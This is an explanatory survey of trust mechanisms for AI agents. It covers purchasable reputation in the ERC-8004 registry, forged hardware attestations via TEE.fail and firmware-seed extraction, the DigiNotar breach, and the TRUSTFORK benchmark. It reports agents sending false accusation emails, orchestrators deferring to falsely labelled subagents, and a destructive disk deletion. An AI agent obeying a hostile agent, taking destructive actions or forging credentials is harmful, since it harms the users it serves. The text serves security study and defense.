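An order can be harmful even when the rightful owner of the key signed it. If Chris had really sent and signed the message about the invented emergency, the signature would have been valid, but the accusations would still have been false. Limits on particular actions can help if they apply no matter who is asking. For example, OpenClaw does not let the agent ban Discord members or change their roles unless someone enables this in the settings. Those settings cover only Discord, so they would not have stopped Ash's emails.

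## Purchased reputation in the ERC-8004 agent registry

ERC-8004 is the Ethereum standard for registering agents and recording feedback on them. Signatures on that feedback do little to protect an agent's reputation score, because anyone can open as many blockchain accounts as they like, at almost no cost, and post validly signed reviews from each one.

A blockchain is a public ledger with identical copies on many computers. Ethereum also runs small programs, called contracts, whose code and data anyone can read. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft of *ERC-8004* in August 2025, and its contracts went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Developers have since put the same contracts on other blockchains, including BNB Smart Chain and Base, where fees are lower.

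### What the three registries hold

The Identity Registry gives each agent a numbered token that points to a registration file, usually stored elsewhere. The file contains the agent's name, a description and the addresses where other programs can reach it. According to Ethereum's text for the standard, the contract can prove that a file belongs to an agent but can't guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless. If an owner sells the token, the buyer also gets the agent's reviews. But the sale clears the agent's payment wallet, and the new owner must prove control of another one, according to Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the guide to one copy of the contracts.

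The Reputation Registry stores feedback. Each record contains the rated agent, the reviewer's account, a number, and up to two free-text tags describing what the number measures. It can also link to a longer file with details such as proof of payment. A reviewer can revoke a record and anyone can attach a reply, but nobody can delete it from the ledger. The contract can also compute a mean score using only feedback from reviewers the reader lists.

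The Validation Registry records verdicts from outside validators. An agent's owner asks a validator to check a piece of work, and the validator responds with a score from 0 to 100. The validator might repeat the job with its own money at stake, or check a mathematical proof or an attestation from secure hardware. These verdicts could be much better evidence than a client's opinion, but the registry has so far run only on test networks.

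The rules for rating agents have loosened over time. In the first draft, an agent had to authorize a client before the client could leave feedback. A later draft kept this requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. In the live contracts, any account can rate any agent that it doesn't own or operate, and the score can be any number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸. *ERC-8004 Trustless Agents Reference Implementation* attributes the open number format to the January 2026 specification.

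The old permission rule did little to prevent self-praise, since a dishonest owner could authorize its own extra accounts. It also let an agent refuse permission to a client who might complain. But it made it harder for strangers to sabotage an agent, and the limit on scores ruled out absurd values.

### Many registrations, few working agents

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, June 2026, revised October 2026) examines everything in the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

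| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

Most registrations are placeholders. The same stock description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 of them, almost all on BNB Smart Chain. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* (OB-David) found that 95% of the 34,338 agents registered on Ethereum by June 9 had no client on record, and that agents rarely rated each other. The registry has kept growing. ASPERN, a little-known analytics site, has counted about 941,000 registrations across all networks, of which 22% had a readable file.

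Xiong and colleagues set four conditions a score must meet before an agent can rely on it when someone may be trying to manipulate it. The values must be comparable, a few bad inputs must not move the score arbitrarily, each report must reflect a real interaction, and manipulation must cost more than it yields. They conclude that the registry's scores fail all four.

### Values that cannot be averaged

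An average is meaningful only if the numbers measure the same thing on the same scale. ERC-8004 deliberately lets developers record anything they like, including star ratings, yes-or-no checks, response times and revenue. The examples in SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* record both a response time of 560 milliseconds and a revenue of $560 as the number 560.

Suppose a client rates an agent 90 out of 100, and a checker records a 1 to show that the agent is reachable. Both reports are favorable, but their mean is 45.5. Adding a response time of 560 milliseconds raises the mean to 217, and a slower response would raise it further.

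A reader can avoid some of this by requesting only one tag, but reviewers use the same tag in different ways. On Ethereum, the middle half of values tagged "review" ran from 4 to 86, apparently because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point scale. The reachability tag has the same problem.

Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the BNB Smart Chain and Base scores of 159 agents rated on both blockchains. If scores measured an agent's general quality, agents that scored well on one blockchain would tend to score well on the other. However, nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which makes any correlation hard to detect. Scores that similar are also of little use for choosing between sellers.

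### How a few ratings move the mean

Suppose an agent has n ratings with a mean of m, and an attacker wants to move the mean to a target τ. With one extra rating of v, the new mean is (nm + v)/(n + 1). Setting this equal to τ gives

v = (n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. To bring its score to zero, the attacker needs a single rating of

v = 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9 ≈ −155,045

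The contract accepts this number. A longer honest record doesn't protect the agent, because the attacker can just choose a larger number. Under the same formula, one huge positive rating can raise an unknown agent to any score.

An obvious repair is to cap each rating at some maximum v_max. The attacker then needs several top ratings instead of one enormous one. If k of them are added, the mean becomes (nm + k × v_max)/(n + k). To reach a threshold τ above the current mean, the attacker needs

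k = n(τ − m) / (v_max − τ), rounded up

An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, while an agent with 1,552 ratings averaging 80 needs 1,552. Capping ratings at 100 therefore makes long histories harder to inflate, but few agents have one. The average rated agent has 2.0 feedback records on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues applied this calculation to ratings that appeared to use a 0–100 scale. On each blockchain, the median agent needed only one top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

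The cap is more effective against sabotage. If no rating can be below zero, no number of bad ratings can bring a mean of 99.9 down to zero. But 171 ratings of zero would still lower the most-rated agent's mean below 90.

Both formulas hold only if the reader counts the attacker's ratings. The standard warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks, and the live contract computes a mean only if the reader supplies a list of reviewers. A careless developer can still get the unfiltered average by listing everyone who ever rated the agent. Other tools apply their own rules. Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registry, averages only values between 0 and 100, so it would ignore a rating of −155,045 but still count a handful of fake 100s.

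### Reports with no visible deal behind them

A reviewer doesn't have to show evidence of having dealt with the agent. The linked file can cite a payment or a task, but 98.7% of reports on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all of those on BNB Smart Chain cite neither.

Reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues also searched Base for the kind of automatic payments that agents make to each other in USDC, a digital dollar. Only 6.2% of the reviewers had ever made one. The researchers often couldn't tell which agent a payment was for, so they counted payments to anyone, which may overstate how many reviewers paid the agents they reviewed.

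But the search would miss payments by card or in another currency, and some honest reviewers have no reason to pay, such as a monitoring service that checks every hour whether an agent responds. The figures show that a reader can't connect most reports to a deal, but they don't show that most of the deals never happened.

### The price of a good score

Posting a report costs only the blockchain's transaction fee. The median fee is $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. The median agent needs one top rating to reach 90, so these are also the median costs of reaching 90.

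The seller in the opening example had a score of 96 from 60 clients. At the median fee, a seller with an empty listing could buy 60 such reports for about $0.16 on Base or $3.30 on Ethereum. Using separate wallets would add a little to the cost, but the contract doesn't require it, and one reviewer on Base posted 1,181 reports on the same agent.

Xiong and colleagues compare these costs with what agents earn. Among agents on Base with at least one payment that the researchers could attribute to them, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one report, and the mean was $16.74. These figures measure agents' past income, not what an attacker would gain by changing an agent's score. A seller with a fake record might earn nothing from it or win a contract worth thousands. Still, the fees are too low to deter anyone who expects to gain even a few cents.

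### Are the reviewers really one party?

A new account can't post a report until someone sends it money for fees, and the blockchain permanently records the sender. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's first funding back through earlier accounts, grouped the reviewers whose money came from a common source, and flagged everyone in those groups as a likely Sybil.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
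|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reports from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no rating without those reports | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

This method could wrongly link unrelated people. Exchanges usually send all their customers' withdrawals from a few shared accounts, so two strangers who withdraw cryptocurrency to new wallets could have the same first funder. The study excludes funders that are contracts, but it describes no step for excluding the ordinary accounts that exchanges commonly use for withdrawals.

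Platforms that set up wallets for their users create the same pattern. In discussing registrations, Xiong and colleagues report that an account associated with a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 agents and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses, and they note that a platform can do this without operating the agents itself. A platform could also fund the wallets of independent reviewers.

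The study's own data give another reason to doubt the funding test. On Base, 770 reports cite a payment, and the test flags 713 of them, the same share as for reports with no evidence. The researchers take this as a sign that the citations are worthless, because anyone can fill in the field. However, 669 reports contain a payment code that matches a real transfer, and all but one of those transfers went to one marketplace's escrow account, so at least 612 of the flagged reports cite a real payment. Some reviewers may have copied a stranger's code from the public ledger, and some sellers may have paid themselves, but some of these reports could also come from real customers whose wallets had a common funder.

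The reviewers' behavior is stronger evidence than their funding. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts that shared a funder wrote 21,863 reports, about three-quarters of all feedback there, including 6,295 in one day. On Ethereum, nine accounts wrote 90 reports on three agents, and 89% of the scores were 100. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets did nothing afterward. Ordinary customers of an exchange would not behave like this. The funding test excludes money sent through a contract, as the Base operator's was, so it can miss Sybils as well as flag innocent reviewers.

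Coordinated reviews are not always bought praise. The large group on BNB Smart Chain gave a score of 70 in 73% of its reports, which someone trying to lift an agent above 90 would be unlikely to do. The group may have been an automated scoring service or a test. Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged reports, the flagged ones raised its score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain and hardly changed it on Base.

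Ethereum therefore best fits the idea of purchased reputation, and inflation there was greatest for agents with a working service, which buyers might actually choose. But mistaken flags also seem most plausible on Ethereum. In the study, flagged reviewers there wrote about three reviews on average, compared with about eleven for unflagged reviewers. That pattern could come from throwaway wallets or from ordinary customers who each left a review or two.

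The flagged shares are better read as the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt than as the share proven fake. That doubt may be reason enough for a buyer's agent to ignore the score. It is a weaker basis for accusing a particular seller, since anyone can post fake praise about a rival to get it flagged. RNWY's *Agent8*, a page on a website that looks for suspicious review patterns, states that a flagged agent may be the beneficiary, the victim or uninvolved.

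### Whether anyone lost money

Xiong and colleagues did not measure whether agents lost money by relying on manipulated scores. The forgery rate for an unfiltered average score above 90 could be close to 100% among attackers willing to spend a few cents. The attack success rate is unknown because it depends on how many buyers' agents use such an average and how heavily they rely on it. Losses so far may be small because the registry has so few working agents and clients.

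The standard's intended defense is for readers to count only feedback from reviewers they trust. If the purchasing agent accepts reports only from ten companies its owner has worked with, a thousand new accounts can't affect the result. An attacker would have to win over one of the ten or steal its key. Quicknode points out that a thief with a reviewer's key can post feedback in the reviewer's name, though a sudden change in the reviewer's pattern may reveal the theft.

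The drawback is that those ten companies will have rated very few sellers, so the agent would get no score for most sellers. ERC-8004 was written with the expectation that other services would fill this gap by rating the reviewers, but according to Xiong and colleagues, no such services exist yet. A missing score is still more useful to a cautious agent than a 96 of unknown origin, unless the agent's designer has told it to treat missing scores as average.

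### Repairing the rating system

The study ends with six recommendations for the standard, none of which the researchers built or tested.

| Weakness | Recommended repair |
|---|---|
| Placeholders look like working agents | A standard test of whether an agent is live, with no reputation for agents that fail it |
| Values are not comparable | A fixed unit, range and direction for each tag, and one standard tag for an overall rating |
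| A few reports can move the mean | A median or trimmed mean, capped values, and a limit on each reviewer's influence |
| Reports need no real dealing | A reference in each report to a payment or task that others can verify |
| Manipulation is cheap | A deposit that a reviewer can lose in a dispute, or more weight for reviewers who paid more |
| One party can pose as many reviewers | A limit on the combined influence of accounts with a common funder or proven identity |

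The repairs for placeholders and incomparable values are the easiest to adopt, because nobody has to judge who is honest. Some developers have already made similar changes. For example, Nuwa's modified version of the contracts limits feedback to values from 0 to 100.

A median stops one extreme value from controlling the score, since an attacker must supply about half of all the reports. However, if an agent has only two honest ratings, three fake ones form a majority, and three reports cost less than a cent on Base. A median therefore works well only for agents with many independent ratings, and few agents have that many.

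Small samples need a different treatment. Chard (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describes Cairn, a rating platform for agents that asks for evidence with each rating, gives old ratings less weight, and pulls scores based on little evidence toward a neutral value. In the simplest version of such a model, an agent with s good reports out of n gets a score of

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

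One good report then gives a score of 0.67 instead of a perfect 1, and sixty give 0.98. Sixty fake reports raise the score as much as sixty real ones, so the model still needs a way to keep fakes out.

Requiring a verified payment would raise the price of a fake report, but a seller can hire itself through a second account and get the money back. It loses only the fees. If each of k fake jobs has a price p, a marketplace takes a share φ, and posting a report costs g, the total cost is

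k(φp + g)

With a 5% marketplace fee, sixty fake jobs at $10 each would cost about $30, compared with $0.16 for sixty reports without payments. This would discourage small frauds but not a seller hoping to steal a large contract. Giving more weight to larger payments has the same limitation, because the seller can also send itself larger sums. Escrow alone doesn't solve this either. A draft Ethereum escrow standard requires an evaluator to confirm that the work is complete before the seller gets paid, but the client may act as the evaluator, so a seller posing as its own client could approve its own work.

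A deposit that dishonest reviewers forfeit would make manipulation expensive, but someone has to decide which reports are dishonest. This may be easy for a late delivery, though it's much harder when a client says a translation was poor and the seller says it was good. The warrants in Lei and colleagues' simulated market worked because a buyer who received a counterfeit could prove it, and many services lack such a clear test.

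Grouping accounts by funder would make the exchange problem affect real users, not just the results of a study. Thousands of people who withdrew money from one exchange might together count as one reviewer, while an attacker with several unconnected sources of money would count as several. Proof of identity would be more accurate, but it needs an issuer who ensures that each person gets only one identity, the kind of authority Douceur found necessary. It could also expose reviewers, since the ledger permanently shows who dealt with whom. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* (2026) proposes credentials that would let agents prove claims such as personhood without adding to that public record, though readers would still have to trust whoever issues the credentials.

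Another approach allows any number of identities but limits how much trust they can gain. *AgentValve* (2026) describes networks in which honest agents extend limited trust to each other, so an attacker gets no more trust from the honest part of the network by creating more accounts in its own part.

Strict rules on evidence and identity also burden honest users. OB-David worries that demanding verifiable interactions would further reduce the number of genuine participants. The rules would hurt new sellers most, because they have few paid jobs to show and few known clients to vouch for them.

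### What has changed since

No released version of the standard appears to adopt the six recommendations. Xiong and colleagues shared their main findings with the Ethereum team and used its feedback in their October revision, which still presents the recommendations as changes for a future version. The two big changes to the standard so far removed the permission requirement and the score limit. Both came before the study and made manipulation easier.

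The Validation Registry has also made little visible progress. In April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it only on test networks, with the main networks pending. Xiong and colleagues found no Validation Registry on a main network by May 13. On June 11, the official project added contracts for another blockchain, 0G, but 0G Labs (2026) mentions only the identity and reputation registries. According to Chain.Love's guide, the validation part is still under revision and an updated specification will follow later in the year.

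Developers in the standard's official discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, are debating what a validator's number should mean. A score of 78 might mean that a second computer reproduced most of a result, or it might be one validator's opinion of whether a trade is wise. One participant who runs a validator of the second kind wants labels to distinguish the two. Without them, the Validation Registry could also end up with values that can't be compared. Another proposal would let a network of validators answer a request together, which would make a single dishonest validator less dangerous as long as the validators are separate parties.

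Another participant in the thread proposed a more basic limit on the use of any score: "Reputation should not become permission." Even perfect scores also can't show whether the program now running is the one that earned them. The developers hope to verify this with attestations from secure hardware, and according to Quicknode, the registry won't launch on the main networks until they finish that part of the design.

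## Forged hardware attestations and certificates

A hardware attestation is a machine's signed report on the program it is running. An agent can check the report remotely. It is much harder to fake than a name or a rating because the signing key comes from a secret inside the processor. In 2025, however, researchers forged such reports with less than $1,000 worth of equipment. In 2011, an intruder similarly obtained hundreds of false website certificates from a company that browsers trusted.

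### How a machine proves what it is running

Suppose the seller in the opening example promises to process the customer records with a published program that deletes them afterward. The buyer's agent can't inspect the seller's server, but the server's processor may have a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that keeps a program and its data out of reach of the machine's own operating system. Intel's versions are called SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the general scheme for checking such a machine from a distance, which engineers call remote attestation. In a typical version it has five steps:

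1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and issues a certificate for a key that comes from it.
2. When the program loads, the TEE computes a hash of its code, called the measurement.
3. The buyer's agent sends a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The TEE signs a report that contains the measurement and the nonce.
5. A verifier, which may be the agent's own software or an outside service, checks the report.

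Let m be the measurement in the report and m* the hash of the published program. Let n be the nonce that the agent sent and n′ the one that came back. The verifier accepts the report if

m = m*, n′ = n, and every signature is valid from the report up to the root key

The root key is the manufacturer's top-level key, which the verifier knows in advance and trusts without further proof. The check on m identifies the program, and the signatures tie the report to a genuine chip. The nonce lets the verifier reject an old report that someone has recorded and resent. The measurement itself may still be old because, as Birkholz and colleagues note, a machine may have taken it at startup, long before signing the report.

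### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report identifies a program but doesn't show that the program behaves well. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that lets a developer prove that a safety filter, or guardrail, checked an agent's answer. A public program containing the filter runs in a TEE and then loads the developer's private agent, in this case an OpenClaw agent. For each question x and answer r, the report also contains

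d = Hash(x, r)

so that nobody can attach it to a different answer. The researchers altered the filter's code 10 times, and the report and the answer 100 times each. The verifier caught every change. Running in the TEE made the system about 34% slower and raised the cost of a server from about 1 cent to 19 cents an hour.

The measurement covers the filter but not the agent, which stays secret. In one test, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe material. A dishonest developer can also study a public filter to find wording that gets past it. A financial news agent could therefore give misleading advice with a valid report attached. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise such a report as proof of safety.

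*AI Identity* (2026) describes the same limit more generally: a TEE runs whatever code it receives and can't verify that an agent's intent is legitimate. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes one response, a system called AEGIS that also attests to behavior by checking an agent's observed actions against limits derived from its authorized job. This could expose an agent that runs the expected program but misuses it, if the limits cover the harmful action.

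A valid report doesn't grant authorization either. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that admits only its own laptops to its network. Someone else's healthy laptop of the same make passes the hardware check but still has no right to connect.

### The TEE.fail attack

All of this assumes that the signing key stays secret. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, first published in October 2025, that extracts such keys from servers. The researchers placed a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket and recorded the traffic with an outdated logic analyzer, an instrument for capturing digital signals. The equipment cost less than $1,000 secondhand. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

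The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognize repeated values without decrypting them. This was a step back from Intel's earlier design for personal computers, and it came with an increase in protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The researchers watched for repeated values while Intel's own attestation software was signing, and worked out the software's secret key from a single signature.

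Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel, which is a serious obstacle for an intruder but not for the server's owner. The article says the attack takes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, says it takes about 15.

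The results differed by manufacturer:

| Manufacturer | Hardware attacked | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Fully updated servers with 5th-generation Xeon processors | The key that certifies a machine's attestation keys |
| AMD | Servers with Zen 5 EPYC processors | A signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine |
| Nvidia | Graphics processors with confidential computing | No key, but another computer's genuine attestation passed as their own |

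A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists both Intel and AMD attestation keys as extracted, but Chuang and colleagues report extracting them only from Intel machines. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), adds 4th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors to the list of affected platforms.

The researchers could use the Intel key to sign any SGX or TDX report. According to the Ritual engineer's post, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The researchers showed on a test copy of BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of Ethereum transactions, that a dishonest operator could read secret settings and trade ahead of users without detection. They also ran an unprotected language model service that passed Nvidia's checks. Data sent to such a service would not have been private, even though the customer had a valid report.

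AMD and Intel both replied that their TEEs aren't meant to stop physical attacks. AMD also wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor already in use, can't change how existing chips encrypt memory.

The manufacturers assume that a data center keeps strangers away from the hardware. That is reasonable for a large cloud company, but many blockchain networks admitted any machine that presented a valid report, regardless of its location. The buyer's agent has the same problem if the seller owns the server, because the seller being verified can also physically tamper with the hardware.

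### Why one key can vouch for many machines

The verifier checks the numbers and signatures in a message but does not inspect the server itself. Normally the TEE fills in the measurement, but an attacker who holds the key can write in m*, copy in the new nonce and sign the result. The report then passes every check, although the published program may not be running anywhere. The nonce does not prevent this, because the attacker can sign a new report for each challenge.

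The Intel key is especially useful to the attacker because it certifies other keys. The attacker can create a new attestation key on any computer and certify it with the stolen key, without further access to the server it was stolen from.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the manufacturer's certificate ties the stolen key to the identifier of the chip it came from. If an attacker used one key to pose as a hundred sellers with a hundred servers, all the servers would appear to run on the same chip. A verifier could notice this if it kept track of identifiers, but not if it checked only whether the chip was genuine.

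### New attacks and fixes in 2026

TEE.fail requires someone to touch the hardware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, managed without that on EPYC Milan, AMD's first server processors with SEV-SNP. AMD had designed the system so that a machine with old, vulnerable firmware could not pass as an updated one. In simplified form, the chip starts from a secret root seed, s(255), and computes a chain of further secrets:

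s(i − 1) = Hash(s(i))

The signing key for each firmware version depends on a secret for that version. A machine running version 20 can compute the secret for version 19 but not for version 21, because nobody can reverse the hash. Anyone with the root seed can compute the secret for every version. Shen and Qin extracted the seed with software alone, starting from old firmware, and could then forge attestation reports for any version, including those in which AMD had fixed the original flaw.

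The researchers told AMD about the two parts of the attack in January and April 2026. AMD replied that the second part needed no action because it depended on the first, which used a known vulnerability. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* calls the first part a legacy attack that modern firmware has blocked since 2021. This may reassure honest operators who keep their servers updated, but it gives little assurance to a remote verifier, because a dishonest operator can deliberately install the old firmware, take the seed, and present reports that name the latest version.

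Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for better memory encryption, which would require new hardware. TEE Anchor instead aims to prove who controls the machine. An organization such as a cloud company or a bank signs a certificate for the identifier of each chip it manages. The verifier performs the usual attestation check and then looks for a matching certificate. A key from an attacker's own server fails because no trusted organization has signed a certificate for that chip. In tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

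Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls particular machines, which is hard to do on a large scale. When the Ritual engineer's post appeared, Amazon and Microsoft already signed for their hardware, but Google did not for its ordinary protected virtual machines, so anyone could run Google's published firmware on their own hardware and produce a report that looked as if it came from one of Google's data centers.

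These schemes protect against outsiders. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's machines and makes the organization responsible for keeping them out. The Milan attack suggests that an insider might not need to open a server, since control of its software and firmware would be enough on that generation of processors.

Blockchain networks have mostly gone back to choosing their members. According to the post, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already had admission rules beyond attestation or added them. Attestation had been attractive because a valid report seemed to make approving members unnecessary.

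### The DigiNotar break-in

Web browsers have long depended on the same kind of trust. A browser accepts a site's certificate if its signatures lead back to a certificate authority on the browser's list, and in 2011 any authority on the list could vouch for any site. In June of that year, an intruder broke into the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch authority with about 50 employees, and made it issue certificates for sites that had never asked for them, including Google, Facebook and Skype.

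DigiNotar's own systems had signed these certificates, so they weren't forgeries in the narrow sense. They let someone who controlled a network connection pose as the real site and read the traffic. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA), cites evidence of almost two months of eavesdropping on email and web browsing in Iran. IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports that there were 531 false certificates for 344 domain names and that about 300,000 Gmail accounts appeared to be compromised.

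DigiNotar learned of the intrusion well before the public did. *Operation Black Tulip* (l33tdawg, 2011), an early summary of the investigation, dates the first compromise to June 17 and DigiNotar's discovery to June 19. The company's owner, VASCO, dated the discovery to July 19. DigiNotar kept quiet until late August, when internet users in Iran ran into certificate problems and someone posted the false Google certificate online.

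De Tomas Colatin explains in *DigiNotar (2011)* that nobody could establish how many false certificates there were, because the intruder had deleted the log files. Withdrawing them one by one was therefore impossible. Google first blocked 247 certificates in its browser, fewer than half of those that investigators eventually found. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, which also invalidated the certificates of its honest customers, including Dutch government services. The Dutch government took over the company's operations on September 3, and DigiNotar was bankrupt before the end of the month.

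### Public logs

The break-in led engineers at Google to develop Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates authorities issue. The logs are built to let outsiders detect if an operator removes or changes an entry. Major browsers now require evidence that a certificate has gone to such logs, so an attacker can't easily use a false one in secret. Google can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

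The logs mainly help with detecting false certificates, which took most of the summer in DigiNotar's case. They don't prevent anyone from issuing one. A log records a false certificate like any other, often with a delay of up to a day, and the site's owner has to check the log to notice it. Somebody must then revoke the certificate.

A similar log would help with the auditing certificate in the seller's listing, because the auditing firm could spot certificates it had not issued. It would do less against an attack like TEE.fail, in which the attacker signs reports privately with a stolen key, so no new certificate from Intel would appear in a log. If verifiers published the reports they received, one chip might show up in suspiciously many places. But the chip's owner, who would normally complain, may be the attacker.

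### Revocation and its delays

Revocation means that an issuer declares a key or certificate invalid before it expires, usually by adding it to a signed list that verifiers download. Between the theft of a key and the moment when a particular agent stops accepting it, the time is

T = time to detect + time to revoke + time until the agent updates its list

TEE.fail built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. In response, Intel revoked the key and asked customers in a notice to make sure their revocation lists dated from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on November 9, twelve days after the research became public. It also warned that a sample checking tool supplied with the bot used an old stored list and would keep accepting the forgeries.

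Detection took no time here because the researchers announced the attack themselves. A thief would keep it secret, and detection could then be by far the longest part of the delay. Once someone notices, Sakurai expects an organization to withdraw its own certificate for a chip faster than a manufacturer can process a report and revoke the key.

An agent also needs a rule for when it can't download the revocation list. If it relies on its old copy, an attacker who can block the download can keep using a revoked key. If it refuses all transactions, an outage at the issuer stops its business. A sensible compromise would be to continue with small, reversible transactions and hold back the customer records.

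### One forgery, many victims

Buying sixty reviews improves one seller's score. A stolen attestation key works against every agent that accepts the same root of trust, so the attacker can spread its cost over all of them. If the key costs C dollars to obtain and N agents accept it, the attacker breaks even at an average gain per agent of

g = C / N

With C = $1,000 and N = 2,000, that is 50 cents. The forgery rate can therefore be a poor guide to the danger. Even if only one attacker in 10,000 can extract a key, that attacker can use it thousands of times or sell forged reports to others. The researchers showed with their bot that this second step is easy to automate.

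Agents may also share a root of trust without their owners realizing it. Automata, a company that checks Intel reports for blockchain applications, runs its verifier on 11 networks, and Chuang and colleagues' forged report passed a test version of it. According to the Ritual engineer's post, projects that rely on this check alone have the same weakness. The researchers name ElizaOS, a framework for building AI agents, among those affected. Credentials that depend on programs running inside TEEs can also have this weakness. *πCreds* (2026), which proposes such credentials, acknowledges that extracting an attestation key completely invalidates the guarantees of attestation.

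Using several machines with different operators helps with some tasks and hurts with others. Suppose each operator has an independent chance p of being dishonest, and N of them do the same job. If the agent compares their results, a false result can go unnoticed only if all of them are dishonest, which has a probability of

pᴺ

If each of them also receives a secret, one dishonest operator is enough to leak it, with a probability of

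1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For p = 5% and three operators, the chance of an unnoticed false result falls from 5% to about 0.01%, but the chance of a leak rises to about 14%. The 0.01% figure is optimistic if all three use the same generation of processor, since a new attack could expose them all at once. The buyer's agent could reasonably hire three sellers to translate public documents and compare their work, but the customer records could leak from each additional seller.

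## False labels among cooperating agents

Using several agents and comparing their work helps only if the comparison is based on the work itself. An AI agent that assigns tasks also sees a label on each of the other agents, such as the name of the model it runs on, and may give the most weight to the agent with the most familiar name. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRUSTFORK, a benchmark for measuring how much such labels determine which agent gets to act.

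### The TRUSTFORK test

In each task, an orchestrator agent can assign work to any of four subagents. Three of them serve the user. The fourth has a private instruction that makes it dangerous. It may ignore risks, follow an attack hidden in the task's material, or try to gain control of important work. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so damage can happen only through a subagent it has given work to.

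The orchestrator sees a possibly false label for each subagent. Depending on the task, the label gives the subagent's model name, its tier (a company's top model or a cheaper one), or whether it belongs to the same model family as the orchestrator, as two of OpenAI's GPT models would. Each of these three kinds of label has a true and a false version, which makes six settings. In a seventh, the subagents are identified only by letters. The researchers combined the seven settings with the three dangerous instructions and three rules on how many subagents to consult (at least one, exactly two, or all four), for a total of 63 tasks in each of 30 scenarios, or 1,890 in all.

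In one scenario, the user asks for more disk space and suggests an installed cleaning tool, which deletes far more than it should. In one run, the orchestrator let a subagent falsely labeled as a member of its own family run the tool, while the real family member only inspected the tool. Another subagent checked the result after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success.

The researchers tested eight models as orchestrators in OpenCode, a program that connects a model to its tools and subagents. They also tested four of the eight in OpenClaw and four in a similar program called Pi. These 16 combinations produced 30,240 runs. A run was valid if the orchestrator consulted as many subagents as the task required, and 27,826 runs were. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, graded the runs.

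### Acting on contradicted advice

The main measure, the captured authority rate, covers runs in which other evidence contradicts the dangerous subagent's advice:

R = K / D

D is the number of such runs, and K is the number of those in which the orchestrator adopts the advice or lets it determine what happens anyway. R averaged 72.0% across the 16 systems, ranging from 48.0% for Minimax-M3 in OpenClaw to 100% for Kimi-K2.6 in OpenCode. On a sample of 96 runs, the grading model agreed with human experts about this event 92.7% of the time.

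The 72% comes from a small part of the data. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction, or 2.7% of all valid runs. If these are the runs in K, D is only about 1,050, an average of 66 per system. They don't give D for each system, and the 72% is an average that counts every system equally, so a few systems with very few contradictions could affect it greatly.

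This may also explain why Kimi-K2.6 had the highest rate but one of the lowest scores for final harm. A high R means an orchestrator handled contradictions badly when they occurred, but contradictions may have been rare.

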